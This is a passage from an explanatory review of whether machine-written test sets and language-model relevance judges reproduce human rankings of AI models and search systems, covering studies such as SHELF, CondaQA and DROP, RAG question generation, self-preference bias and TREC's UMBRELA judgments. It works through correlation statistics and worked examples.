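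Changing the generator affected the correlation less than in Majurski and Matuszek's study. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.933 with GPT-4o and 0.884 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with 0.931 with GPT-4o mini. BenchMaker's checks may have reduced its dependence on the generator, but three generators are too few to tell. The 21 tested models range from Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, to DeepSeek-V3, and such a wide range of ability raises any correlation. The paper compares each generated test only with its own human counterpart, so it doesn't show whether the generated mathematics test would have matched the human commonsense ranking nearly as well.

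The developers also argue that wrong answer keys needn't spoil a ranking. Suppose a fraction K of the questions have random keys and every model matches those keys with the same probability p. A model whose true accuracy is θ then has an expected score of

π = (1 − K)θ + Kp

For two models A and B, the term Kp cancels:

π_A − π_B = (1 − K)(θ_A − θ_B)

The better model therefore stays ahead on average, but the gap shrinks, so a test needs roughly 1/(1 − K)² times as many questions to detect it as reliably. That means about 17% more questions when 7.5% of the keys are wrong and about twice as many when 30% are.

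The assumption that p is the same for every model is also doubtful, because a model related to the generator may make the same mistakes and get credit for them. If 10% of the keys are wrong, and model A matches 60% of those while model B matches 20%, A gains four points on B. The wrong keys also reduce a true four-point lead for B to 3.6 points, so A would score higher than B.

Other comparisons have found much less agreement. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that rankings of five language models in document-search systems differed substantially between human- and machine-written questions.

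### Machine-written documents

In *SHELF*, released in September 2026, Michael Bommarito tested the claim that document-based benchmarks can reproduce human rankings. His test applies to that claim only by analogy, because SHELF generates documents instead of questions. It starts from labels, such as a Library of Congress subject class, and has models write texts to fit them. The released collection has 62,899 documents from 25 writing models. SHELF mostly tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can sort and search texts by meaning.

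Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models by how well they helped sort texts into 21 subject classes. He ranked them separately on SHELF and on two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg, an archive of older books, and English catalogue records from university libraries. The rank correlation was 0.87 between SHELF and Gutenberg (95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.77 between SHELF and the catalogue records (0.43 to 0.96). The correlation between the two human-written collections was higher, at 0.96, but the intervals overlap.

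He then repeated the comparison with three other tasks: searching by subject, grouping similar texts and judging whether two texts share a subject. Before running them, he decided that success would require at least three of the four tasks to reach a correlation of 0.6 with both human collections, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. All four did. The tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so they aren't four independent confirmations, but the rule prevented him from reporting only the task with the best result. The result also held when he removed three weak models, although the lowest correlation fell to 0.66.

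The claim therefore held up in this setting. It is less clear whether the rankings reflect skill at recognising subjects. Within SHELF, the subject ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking on a different task, identifying a text's genre. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, subject rankings on different collections should correlate more strongly than that. The SHELF and Gutenberg rankings correlate only slightly more strongly (0.87), and the SHELF and catalogue record rankings correlate less strongly (0.77).

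Scores on SHELF did not carry over to the human collections. Bommarito trained a simple classifier based on word frequencies and measured it by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each subject class equal weight. When trained and tested on the same collection, the classifier scored 0.88 on SHELF, 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on the catalogue records, so SHELF was by far the easiest to classify. The version trained on SHELF scored only 0.32 on Gutenberg. Transfer between the human collections was just as poor, with a classifier trained on Gutenberg scoring 0.21 on the catalogue records, so the problem is not peculiar to machine-written text.

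The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of SHELF's documents, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. When Bommarito deleted the words that made up a document's own labels, the embedding models lost 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on Gutenberg. These words had made the test easier for nearly every model, and deleting them hardly changed the order of the models (rho 0.99).

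### Valid questions that were easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied difficulty directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting figures in a passage.

Both tests use small edits to detect models that rely on surface clues. One CondaQA passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, only the car survives. The exception no longer covers the guitar, so a model's answer about whether he could still play it should change. CondaQA asks each question about the original passage and three edited versions, and a model passes only if it answers correctly for all four.

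One of the researchers checked 100 or more items of each kind against the guidelines for the original tests:

| Generated item | Share valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| CondaQA edits that reword the negation | 96.5% |
| CondaQA edits that change what is negated | 88.6% |
| CondaQA edits that remove the negation | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 65.0% |
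| DROP edits that change the order of events | 86.0% |

The researchers reached these rates only after rewriting the prompts over several rounds. With the instructions that human workers had received, at most a quarter of the generated CondaQA questions were valid. In the final version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage and filtered them. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human items without knowing which was which. They were stricter overall, but in four of six categories they judged more of the generated items valid than of the human ones.

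For the difficulty comparison, Gill and colleagues kept only the generated items that passed the validity check and that at least two of three people answered the same way. The table shows percentages for both datasets: accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score based on how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
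|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

On average, models scored 9 points higher on the generated version of CondaQA than on the human-written one, and 20 points higher on the generated version of DROP. The share of DROP question pairs that models got entirely right rose from 40% to 65%. The average on complete CondaQA bundles barely changed, and Gemini and Llama did worse on the generated version.

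The DROP gap is probably overstated. On a larger set of original DROP questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, far above their scores on the sample used here. Measured against that set, their gains on the generated version would be about 8 and 4 points instead of 17 and 22. DROP's creators accepted only questions that an early reading model could not answer, but Gill and colleagues did not apply this filter. Some of the lost difficulty may therefore come from the missing filter rather than from replacing the human writers.

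The paper concludes that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for comparing models, because the models' ranking changed on CondaQA. On the scores above, the rank correlation between the human and generated versions is about −0.18 for CondaQA but 0.96 for DROP. The CondaQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published percentages fit a test of only 59 questions per version, which would give each score a standard error of about six points. Six of the seven models scored within seven points of one another on the human version, so even a second set of human questions might well have reordered them.

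For complete bundles, the ranking almost entirely reversed between the human and machine-written versions (rho −0.97), with GPT-4o moving from last to first and Gemini from first to last. Each version had only about 44 bundles, but a random shuffle would seldom produce such a thorough reversal. The three OpenAI models ranked lowest on the human version and highest on the version written by an OpenAI model, where one of them tied with Qwen. This may reflect an advantage for models from the same company as the generator, although accuracy on single questions shows no such pattern.

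Gill and colleagues think the generated tests lost some of the variety and creativity of human writing. The human workers interpreted the instructions in slightly different ways and sometimes added flourishes. Their edits could look careless beside generated ones that followed the definition closely, but they were harder for the models. Human CondaQA questions also tended to be longer, but length alone can't make a question hard, since the longest questions in Majurski and Matuszek's study were often the easiest. Gill and colleagues also suspect that breaking the task into steps in their prompts and filtering the results made the generated questions more valid but simpler.

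GPT-4 Turbo is more than two years old, and newer models may write harder questions. A higher validity rate would not show that their questions are harder.

### Why a valid test can keep the ranking and measure less

Reviewers check validity one question at a time, so they can reject a confusing question but will not notice that a generator never wrote the subtle ones. Those missing questions also affect how difficult the test set is. If strong models are better at both easy and hard questions, the ranking of models can stay the same even when every hard question is missing.

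Suppose a human test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions. Model A gets 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and model B gets 96% and 30%. Their expected scores are 86.8% and 69.6%. On a generated test with 100 easy questions, their expected scores would be 98% and 96%. Even if every question is valid, A would score no higher than B about a quarter of the time by chance, which would almost never happen on the human test. More easy questions would make the ranking reliable again, but the test still wouldn't show that B fails most hard questions.

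The DROP results show a milder version of this. The ranking hardly changed, but the best model's distance from a perfect score fell from 25 points to 7, leaving much less room to measure improvement. The hard questions may also be the best test of the intended skill. If a model can answer most questions about a passage without working out what a negation covers, its score reflects general reading ability more than skill with negation, and strong models tend to lead on both.

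To get harder questions, BenchMaker treats a question as difficult if the generator often fails to reach the answer in its own key, and shows the generator the hardest questions as examples to surpass. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reports that this and other changes raised the tested models' error rate on the hardest mathematics questions from 43% to 65%, the same as on the human benchmark. But an LLM judge's rating of the answer keys fell from 0.99 to 0.92, on a scale where the human benchmark scores 1.

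A generator can fail its own question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the procedure favours both kinds of question. Earlier in BenchMaker's development, changes that corrected wrong keys lowered the error rate on the hardest questions from 55% to 43%. Matching the human error rate is therefore not enough to show that the difficulty is real, so someone still has to work through the hardest questions and check the answers.

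## Question answering over documents: agreement on one comparison and not on another

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then answers the question from those passages. Companies use RAG systems to answer questions about their own manuals and policies. They seldom have real questions with checked answers to test these systems on, so many generate a test set.

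*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* by van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx compares question-answering systems that differ in either their search settings or the model that writes the answers. Tests with human-written and machine-written questions mostly gave the same result for which search settings were best, but not for which model was best.

### Two experiments with the same questions

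The researchers used four datasets, each with 94 to 100 human-written questions. SQuAD and ASQA are public and based on Wikipedia. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contain questions that people asked chatbots at the software company Pega, with answers that experts corrected. GPT-4o then wrote another 100 questions and answers for each dataset from a sample of the documents. The researchers kept the prompt simple and did not filter out bad questions, because they wanted to test the plainest version of the method.

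Experiment A compared four systems that all used GPT-4o mini to write the answers. One gave the model a single passage, another up to five and another up to ten. The fourth always gave it ten, even if some were a poor match for the question. Experiment B kept the search settings fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model was missing from the Sales test.

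For each dataset and metric, they measured how well the human and machine-written questions agreed on the ranking, using Kendall's tau. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Search settings varied, average tau | Answering model varied, average tau | Answering model varied, range over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.84 | −0.35 | −1.00 to 0.40 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | −0.30 | −1.00 to 0.60 |
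| Semantic similarity | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.40 |
| Context precision | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.67 to 0.80 |

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference answer, while semantic similarity compares the meanings of the two answers. Context precision uses a language model to judge whether the useful passages came near the top of the search results.

The study has no significance tests because it compared so few systems. But if the two rankings were unrelated, an average over four datasets would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25. The averages of 0.84 and 0.67 are too high to be luck. The negative averages in Experiment B are within two standard deviations of zero, so they are only weak evidence that the machine-written questions tend to reverse the human ranking. The questions are more likely uninformative about it. Even the complete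 reversal on Sales, where BLEU and ROUGE both had a tau of −1, would happen by chance 1 time in 24 with four models.

The agreement in Experiment A is also less impressive than it looks, because systems that fetched more text usually scored higher on both sets of questions. Sorting the systems by the number of passages they fetched, without asking any questions, would probably have reproduced much of the ranking.

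Context precision was the exception in Experiment A. It was high for every system on the machine-written questions, because GPT-4o had written each question from one document and the best-matching passage was usually enough to answer it. On most of the human sets, the system with only one passage did clearly worse. A developer relying on this metric and the machine-written questions might have concluded that one passage was enough.

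### Why changing the model could matter more

All four systems in Experiment A used the same model, so their answers had a similar style. Suppose a metric gives an answer up to six extra points for being phrased like the reference answer. If every system gets four extra points, their order doesn't change. In Experiment B, one model might get six extra points and another only one. If the second model was really three points better, it would finish two points behind.

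Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes for the disagreement in Experiment B. One is task mismatch, meaning that the human-written and GPT-4o-written sets ask for different things. SQuAD's human answers average about four words, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences. A model that answers briefly will do better on the human-written set, and a wordier one may do better on GPT-4o's. In ASQA, people asked deliberately ambiguous questions, such as how many state parks there are in Virginia (the number has changed over time), whereas GPT-4o asked, for example, which award an actor had won at a particular film festival in 2009.

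Good evidence shows that the sets differ, but there is less evidence that this caused the disagreement. In Experiment A, agreement was highest on ASQA and Launchpad, where the human and machine-written texts were closest in length. In Experiment B, average agreement over all eight metrics was highest on SQuAD (0.29), which had one of the worst mismatches in length, and was −0.07 on Launchpad. Differences in length therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. The style of the reference answers can't fully explain it either, because the rankings also disagreed on two metrics that don't use those answers, faithfulness to the passages and relevance to the question.

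The other suggested cause is stylistic bias. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and was also one of the five models being ranked, so the test may have favoured it. The study can't confirm this because GPT-4o was the only model that wrote questions. A proper test would have several models write questions and check whether each one ranks higher on its own questions than on the others'.

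Noise may also have contributed, since each set had only about 100 questions and the study had no second human set for comparison.

### Do models do better on tests they wrote?

*MTRAG* (2025), an IBM benchmark of conversations about documents, has some of the most direct evidence for RAG systems. Its developers tested five models on both human-made conversations and conversations generated by Mixtral 8x22B, which was also one of the five models. All five were more faithful to the passages on the generated conversations, but Mixtral's scores rose the most. On one measure of faithfulness, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, while no other model gained more than 0.10. On another, which compares an answer's meaning with that of the passages, Mixtral ranked fourth on the human-made conversations and first on the generated ones.

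Unanswerable questions explain part of Mixtral's gain on the first measure. Mixtral scored zero on the questions in the human set that the passages can't answer, and the generated set had few such questions. But Mixtral scored only 0.68 on the answerable human questions, so it still gained 0.11 when the unanswerable ones are left out, compared with at most 0.04 for the other models. This is consistent with an advantage for the model that generated the questions, though results from one generator can't prove it.

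Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, ran the fuller test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for all three to translate into English. When each model also judged the translations, it ranked itself first on average, 0.26 to 0.55 places higher out of three than the other two ranked it. When an independent metric scored the translations instead, the advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. A model therefore seems to gain some advantage from writing the test and a further advantage from judging it.

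They trace the advantage partly to style. Texts by the same model resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even across different topics. However, they chose languages that the models write poorly, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. They expect such differences to be minimal in widely used languages, so the effect on English questions about company documents could be much smaller.

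Style may not even be the main cause. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and compared the results with human-made tests. On average, a model's score relative to the group was 0.10 higher on its own mathematics test and 0.06 higher on its own language test. They then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in language understanding |
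|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key that the model repeats when tested | 67% | 80% |
| Questions on subjects the model is good at | 18% | 11% |
| Wording that suits the model | 15% | 9% |

These shares are approximate, because the three effects add up to more than the total bias and OpenAI's o3-mini was used in place of human annotators. These tests score answers only as right or wrong, whereas BLEU and ROUGE directly give higher scores for similar wording, so style probably matters more in a comparison like Experiment B.

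The bias also varies widely between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use online tools, found that models scored on average only 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks written by a model from their own family. But GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse. GLM-5.1 ranked second overall with 50.3%, but without its family's tasks it scored 46.4%, level with third place.

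*BenchBench* (2026) likewise found that most model families had a small advantage on questions they had written themselves, while Claude and Qwen3 had a disadvantage. Its developers point out that a family may do badly on its own questions because it writes harder ones. For coding tasks, *DevBench* (2026) tested for favouritism with three generators and found no significant effect after allowing for differences between the models and between the generators.

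Stylistic bias is therefore a plausible cause of the disagreement in Experiment B, but nobody can assume its size or even its direction for a particular model. It is safest to leave the generator and related models out of the ranking. If they have to be included, several models can share the work of writing questions. Yuan and colleagues did this and had the models rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. The average correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

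### Human questions with a machine judge

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, found much closer agreement, even though its systems differed in both search method and answering model. It ranked ten RAG systems on three datasets. Nine combined one of three search methods with one of three models, and the tenth was an older system from Facebook. The average tau between the ARES rankings and the correct ones was 0.91 for passage relevance. For answer relevance, the reported average is 0.97, although the figures for the three datasets average 0.99.

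This is consistent with Experiment B, because the test questions came from existing human datasets. ARES uses machine-written questions only to train its judges, which are small language models that mark passages and answers as good or bad. It also uses about 150 to 300 human labels to correct for the judges' mistakes. The result supports machine grading of human-written questions with the help of some human labels, but it doesn't show whether machine-written questions would give the same ranking.

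Agreement depended on the human labels. In another experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine artificial systems with known success rates, spaced 2.5 points apart. On one dataset, tau for passage relevance was 1.0 with 400 labels, 0.72 with 150 and 0.44 with 100. When GPT-4 supplied the labels instead of people, tau fell in five of six comparisons.

ARES also worked less well outside its training setting. A judge trained on English questions about Wikipedia still ranked systems well on some other English datasets. But its tau was 0.33 on questions in other languages and 0.28 on computer code, a weakness that the English results alone would not have shown.

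### Later comparisons

By 2026, the models in Experiment B were out of date. In Pega's *AI Lab* (2026), van der Putten notes that the work was already well over a year old when the proceedings came out that May. He still recommends adding machine-written questions to a company's few real ones, but advises readers to check the best settings on their own data. No one seems to have repeated Experiment B with current models, though two studies from autumn 2026 compare newer search systems on human-written and machine-written questions.

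In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary search methods and six AI agents that can search repeatedly and read what they find. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, each with two kinds of software. The agents did better than ordinary search on both human-written and machine-written questions. The researchers also compared every pair of models with each kind of software on two document collections, for 12 comparisons in all. The larger model was clearly ahead in all 12 on the machine-written questions, but in only four on the human-written ones.

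The human test was probably the weaker one here. In one collection, every system found the right document on every run for 91% of the human questions, compared with 12% of the machine-written ones, so the human questions could hardly separate good systems. A reproduction check that treated the human results as correct would have counted the disagreement against the machine-written test. But the expected order of the models is only an assumption based on their general capability, so the result doesn't show that the machine-written questions test what real users need.

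In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) did have questions from likely users. They were building a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw and compared 1,851 questions from Google's Gemini Notebook with 322 that students submitted in a survey. The table shows how often the right page was among the first five results, using the 165 student questions that one page could answer.

| Search system | Machine-written questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
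|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Search by meaning (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Search by meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Adding keyword search improved the results on the machine-written questions by almost five points. It made the results on the student questions slightly worse, but only by three questions, so the systems were effectively tied. Kucia and Gawlik attribute the different outcomes to question length. The machine-written questions averaged 15.7 words, which gave the keyword search plenty to match, while the student questions averaged 6.8 words and included ones like "Timetable?" Choosing the system that scored best on the machine-written questions would have made the chatbot slower for no visible benefit.

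This makes it harder to conclude from Experiment A that machine-written questions are reliable for choosing search settings. Fetching more passages helped with both human and machine-written questions, so the rankings agreed. Keyword search helped mainly with long questions, which only the machine had written. Agreement on one kind of change to a system therefore supports using machine-written questions to evaluate changes of that kind. For a different kind of change, a developer has to consider whether it would help as much with real questions, and preferably test this.

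The student questions are an imperfect standard too. They came from 89 people filling in a survey, who may have written less than they would to a chatbot. The questions also concentrated on a few popular pages. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the student questions, the same as the best real system, and 23.3% on the machine-written ones.

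Another 157 student questions had no single page that answered them, often because they needed live or personal information. The machine-written set had no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot would admit that it didn't know. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before choosing a system. That many should be enough to reveal short or unanswerable questions, but not to rank systems a few points apart.

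## Search evaluation: replacing human relevance judges and keeping the ranking

In the chatbot studies above, researchers changed the questions and checked whether the ranking of systems stayed the same. Search engine researchers have long run a simpler check. They keep the questions and documents, change only who grades the results, and usually compare dozens of systems instead of four or five.

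Language models now rank a full set of competing search systems much as human judges do. They do worse at ordering the best few systems, and they can badly overrate a system that uses a similar model to choose its results.

### How TREC ranks search systems

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1991, is a yearly exercise in which research teams test their search systems on the same tasks. A TREC test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (queries or descriptions of what someone wants to find), and relevance judgments of which documents answer each topic.

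Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so NIST uses pooling. Each team submits one or more runs. A run is one system's ranked lists of results for all the topics. NIST merges the top results from the runs into a pool, and an assessor judges every document in it. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) puts the usual workload at six contractors for two to four weeks, which is an obvious reason to automate the judging.

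The judgments give every run a score. A common one is nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which covers the first 20 results and gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. If gᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position i, then in its simplest form

DCG@20 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 20

A document with grade 3 adds 3 points in first position and 1.5 in third. Dividing a list's DCG@20 by the DCG@20 of the best possible ordering gives its nDCG@20, so a perfect list scores 1. A run's score is its average nDCG@20 over all topics, and sorting the runs by score gives the ranking.

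### Judges who disagree, and judgments made at random

People often disagree about whether a document is relevant, but Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that this hardly affects how systems rank. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees describes an experiment that had three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics and ranked the same runs with different combinations of them. A summary from TREC gives a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets. The scores changed with the assessor, so Voorhees treats only comparisons between systems as meaningful.

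The 0.938 figure is a useful yardstick for automatic judges. Two people's judgments can produce slightly different rankings, so a model that comes equally close to a perfect match may be as good a judge as a second person.

Voorhees's result made Soboroff wonder how random the judgments could be before the ranking became unreliable. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) labelled randomly chosen documents from the pool as relevant. The rankings still resembled the official ones, with a tau of 0.39 to 0.52 in the five years of TREC that Aslam and Savell (2003) examined in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*. But the best systems were ranked among the poor ones.

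Aslam and Savell explained this by showing that the random method was measuring how much a system resembled the others. For each pair of systems, they divided the number of documents that both returned by the number that at least one returned, then averaged each system's overlap with all the others. Ranking systems by this average alone came close to the ranking from random judgments, with a tau of 0.75 to 0.86.

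Resemblance to other systems is a fair guide to quality for most systems, because several of them tend to find the same relevant documents. Soboroff reports that in one year of TREC, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document in the pool and only three returned each irrelevant one. Resemblance fails as a guide for an exceptionally good system, which finds relevant documents that the others miss and so looks as unusual as a very bad one.

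### Human and machine judgments at TREC 2024

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine judgments in the search part of TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. For this part, 19 teams submitted 77 runs, each of which returned passages from a collection of 113.5 million for 301 queries. The queries came from recent Bing searches, and the organisers released them shortly before the deadline so that models were unlikely to have seen any judgments in training.

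The machine judge was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) had already tried it on TREC data from 2019 to 2023 in their paper *UMBRELA*. In the 2024 track, the tool prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matched that and how trustworthy the passage was. The model then graded the passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query, with at least part of an answer).

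NIST's assessors used the same four grades under three procedures. They judged 27 queries without any help. For another 29, UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0. For a further 30, it did the same, and the assessors also saw its grades for the remaining passages and could change them. The fourth procedure was fully automatic and covered all 301 queries. On the 27 queries that people judged unaided, UMBRELA's rankings agreed with theirs as follows:

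| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over all queries | Tau for one query at a time, average |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 (share of the relevant passages that the run found) | 0.929 | 0.829 |

The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA reversed the order of about 160 of them. The figures in the middle column are close to the 0.938 between human judges, although that figure came from different systems and a different measure. Agreement was weaker when averaged over fewer queries. With a random nine of the 27 queries, the tau for nDCG@20 fell from 0.89 to 0.77 on average.

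Agreement on individual passages was much lower. UMBRELA gave its top grade to roughly 890 passages, but the assessors gave the same grade to only 263 of them and put 384 one grade lower. The assessors were generally stricter, grading an average of 172 passages per query as irrelevant, compared with 108 for UMBRELA. In one case from the assisted judging, the query was about what change Marius made in the Roman empire, and a passage described him through clues without naming him. UMBRELA identified him and gave the top grade, while the assessor gave 0. Assessors were sometimes wrong too. For a query about cancer rates "on the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent.

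If such errors affect all runs alike, they narrow the gaps between runs but usually preserve their order, as wrong answer keys do. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of relevant passages and 20% of irrelevant ones. A run whose results are 70% relevant then appears 62% relevant (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), while one whose results are 50% relevant still appears 50% relevant.

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judging for comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC. They also found no clear benefit from having people work with the model, because rankings from the assisted judgments were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's were. This second finding is weaker. UMBRELA judged the same queries as the unaided assessors, but the assisted judgments covered different queries, which by itself lowers agreement. No query had a second assessor, as the researchers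 acknowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was normal for two competent judges.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 track used longer queries of two or three sentences and replaced the single judge with an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three models with downloadable weights. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 46 search runs on 22 queries that people and the ensemble both judged. The tau between the two sets of nDCG@30 scores is about 0.92.

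The human and automatic judgments put the same ten runs in the top ten, with the first two in the same order. Within the top ten, however, tau was only 0.51. The run ranked fourth by the human judgments came eighth on the automatic ones, and the run ranked ninth came fifth. Many of these swaps may be noise, since the human scores of the runs ranked fourth to ninth were within 0.013 of one another.

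Single automatic judgments still agreed poorly with the assessors' judgments. Teams and organisers submitted 36 sets of automatic judgments, and the best set matched the assessors' grade on a five-grade scale 34% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.21. Another set matched 32% of the grades but had a kappa of zero, so the raw percentage is a poor measure of how good a judge is.

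The track also scored written answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B checked whether each sentence was supported by the passage it cited. The model ranked the systems similarly to the human assessors but gave higher scores. One system received 0.58 from the model and 0.37 from the assessors.

For another measure, judges checked how many key facts an answer contained. Agreement with the fully manual ranking was weakest when models chose the relevant documents, listed the facts and looked for them in the answers. It was higher when people chose the documents, and highest when people also edited the list of facts and left only the matching to a model. For similar tasks in the 2024 track, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites a tau of about 0.8 for checking citations and 0.727 to 0.901 for checking facts.

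Whether model judgments produce the same ranking as human ones can also depend on the metric. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which model and human judgments gave similar rankings on nDCG, but not on precision or recall within the first ten results.

### How a high tau can hide the wrong winner

Researchers often use a test collection to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue that agreement across all systems is the wrong check for this purpose. They recalculated the results of the 2024 track using 75 runs and found a tau of 0.89 overall and about 0.85 among the best 60, but 0.51 among the best 20. UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth on the human judgments, and the top run on the human judgments ranked sixth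 on UMBRELA's.

A small example shows how both figures can be true. Take 20 systems and suppose that an automatic judge orders them perfectly except for the top three, which it puts in reverse. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of systems, and only three of them are in the wrong order:

τ = (187 − 3) / 190 = 0.968

The judge has put the best system third and the third-best first, so tau among the top three is −1, yet the overall tau of 0.968 looks like excellent agreement. Reversing the bottom three instead would give the same overall tau, but few people would mind that error.

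Soboroff notes that some researchers use versions of tau that give more weight to the top of the list. One of these, AP correlation, takes each system below first place in the new ranking and finds what share of the systems above it belong there. If C(i) is the number of systems correctly above the one in position i, then

τ_AP = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ C(i) / (i − 1) − 1, for i = 2 to n

If the top three systems are reversed, those in second and third place each contribute 0 and the other 17 each contribute 1, so τ_AP = 2 × 17/19 − 1 = 0.79. If the bottom three are reversed, τ_AP is 0.98. Reporting τ_AP, or just the tau among the leading systems, would make errors at the top much easier to see.

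In the 2024 track, the best 20 runs account for 190 of the 2,775 pairs of runs. A tau of 0.51 among these 20 means that about 47 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order, but this lowered the overall tau by only about 0.03.

It is less clear that UMBRELA caused all 47. The best systems have similar scores, and with 27 queries even a second human assessor might have reordered many of them. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise could explain some of the differences. In the 2025 data, tau among the best 20 runs was 0.81, although 20 runs out of 46 cover a wider range of quality than 20 out of 75. A fairer test would have two people judge the same queries independently and compare their agreement on the top 20 with the model's agreement with a person. Until then, the 2024 result is good evidence against using UMBRELA alone to pick the best system, but it doesn't show that one human assessor could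 pick it reliably.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff objects to model-written judgments even when they match human ones well. He argues that a search system and an assessor both predict which documents are relevant, but researchers score the system by treating the assessor's predictions as the truth. A system therefore gets the highest possible score by ranking every document the assessor marked as relevant above all the others. If it departs from those judgments, it loses points, even if it is right and the assessor is wrong.

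Suppose documents A, B and D are relevant, but the model that writes the answer key marks A, B and C as relevant. A system that returns A, B and C gets 100%, although C is irrelevant. A system that returns A, B and D makes no mistakes but gets 67%. The evaluation can't distinguish this system, which is better than the key, from one that is slightly worse than the key.

Soboroff accepts that the same limit applies to human judgments. He finds it tolerable there because search systems are meant to understand documents as well as people do, so human performance is a sensible ideal. A language model is a poor ideal because developers already use such models inside search systems. If an old model is the judge, a system built on a better model may score lower than one built on the old model, because its results differ from the old model's mistaken judgments. GPT-4o, the judge in 2024, is now far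 behind the models available to search developers.

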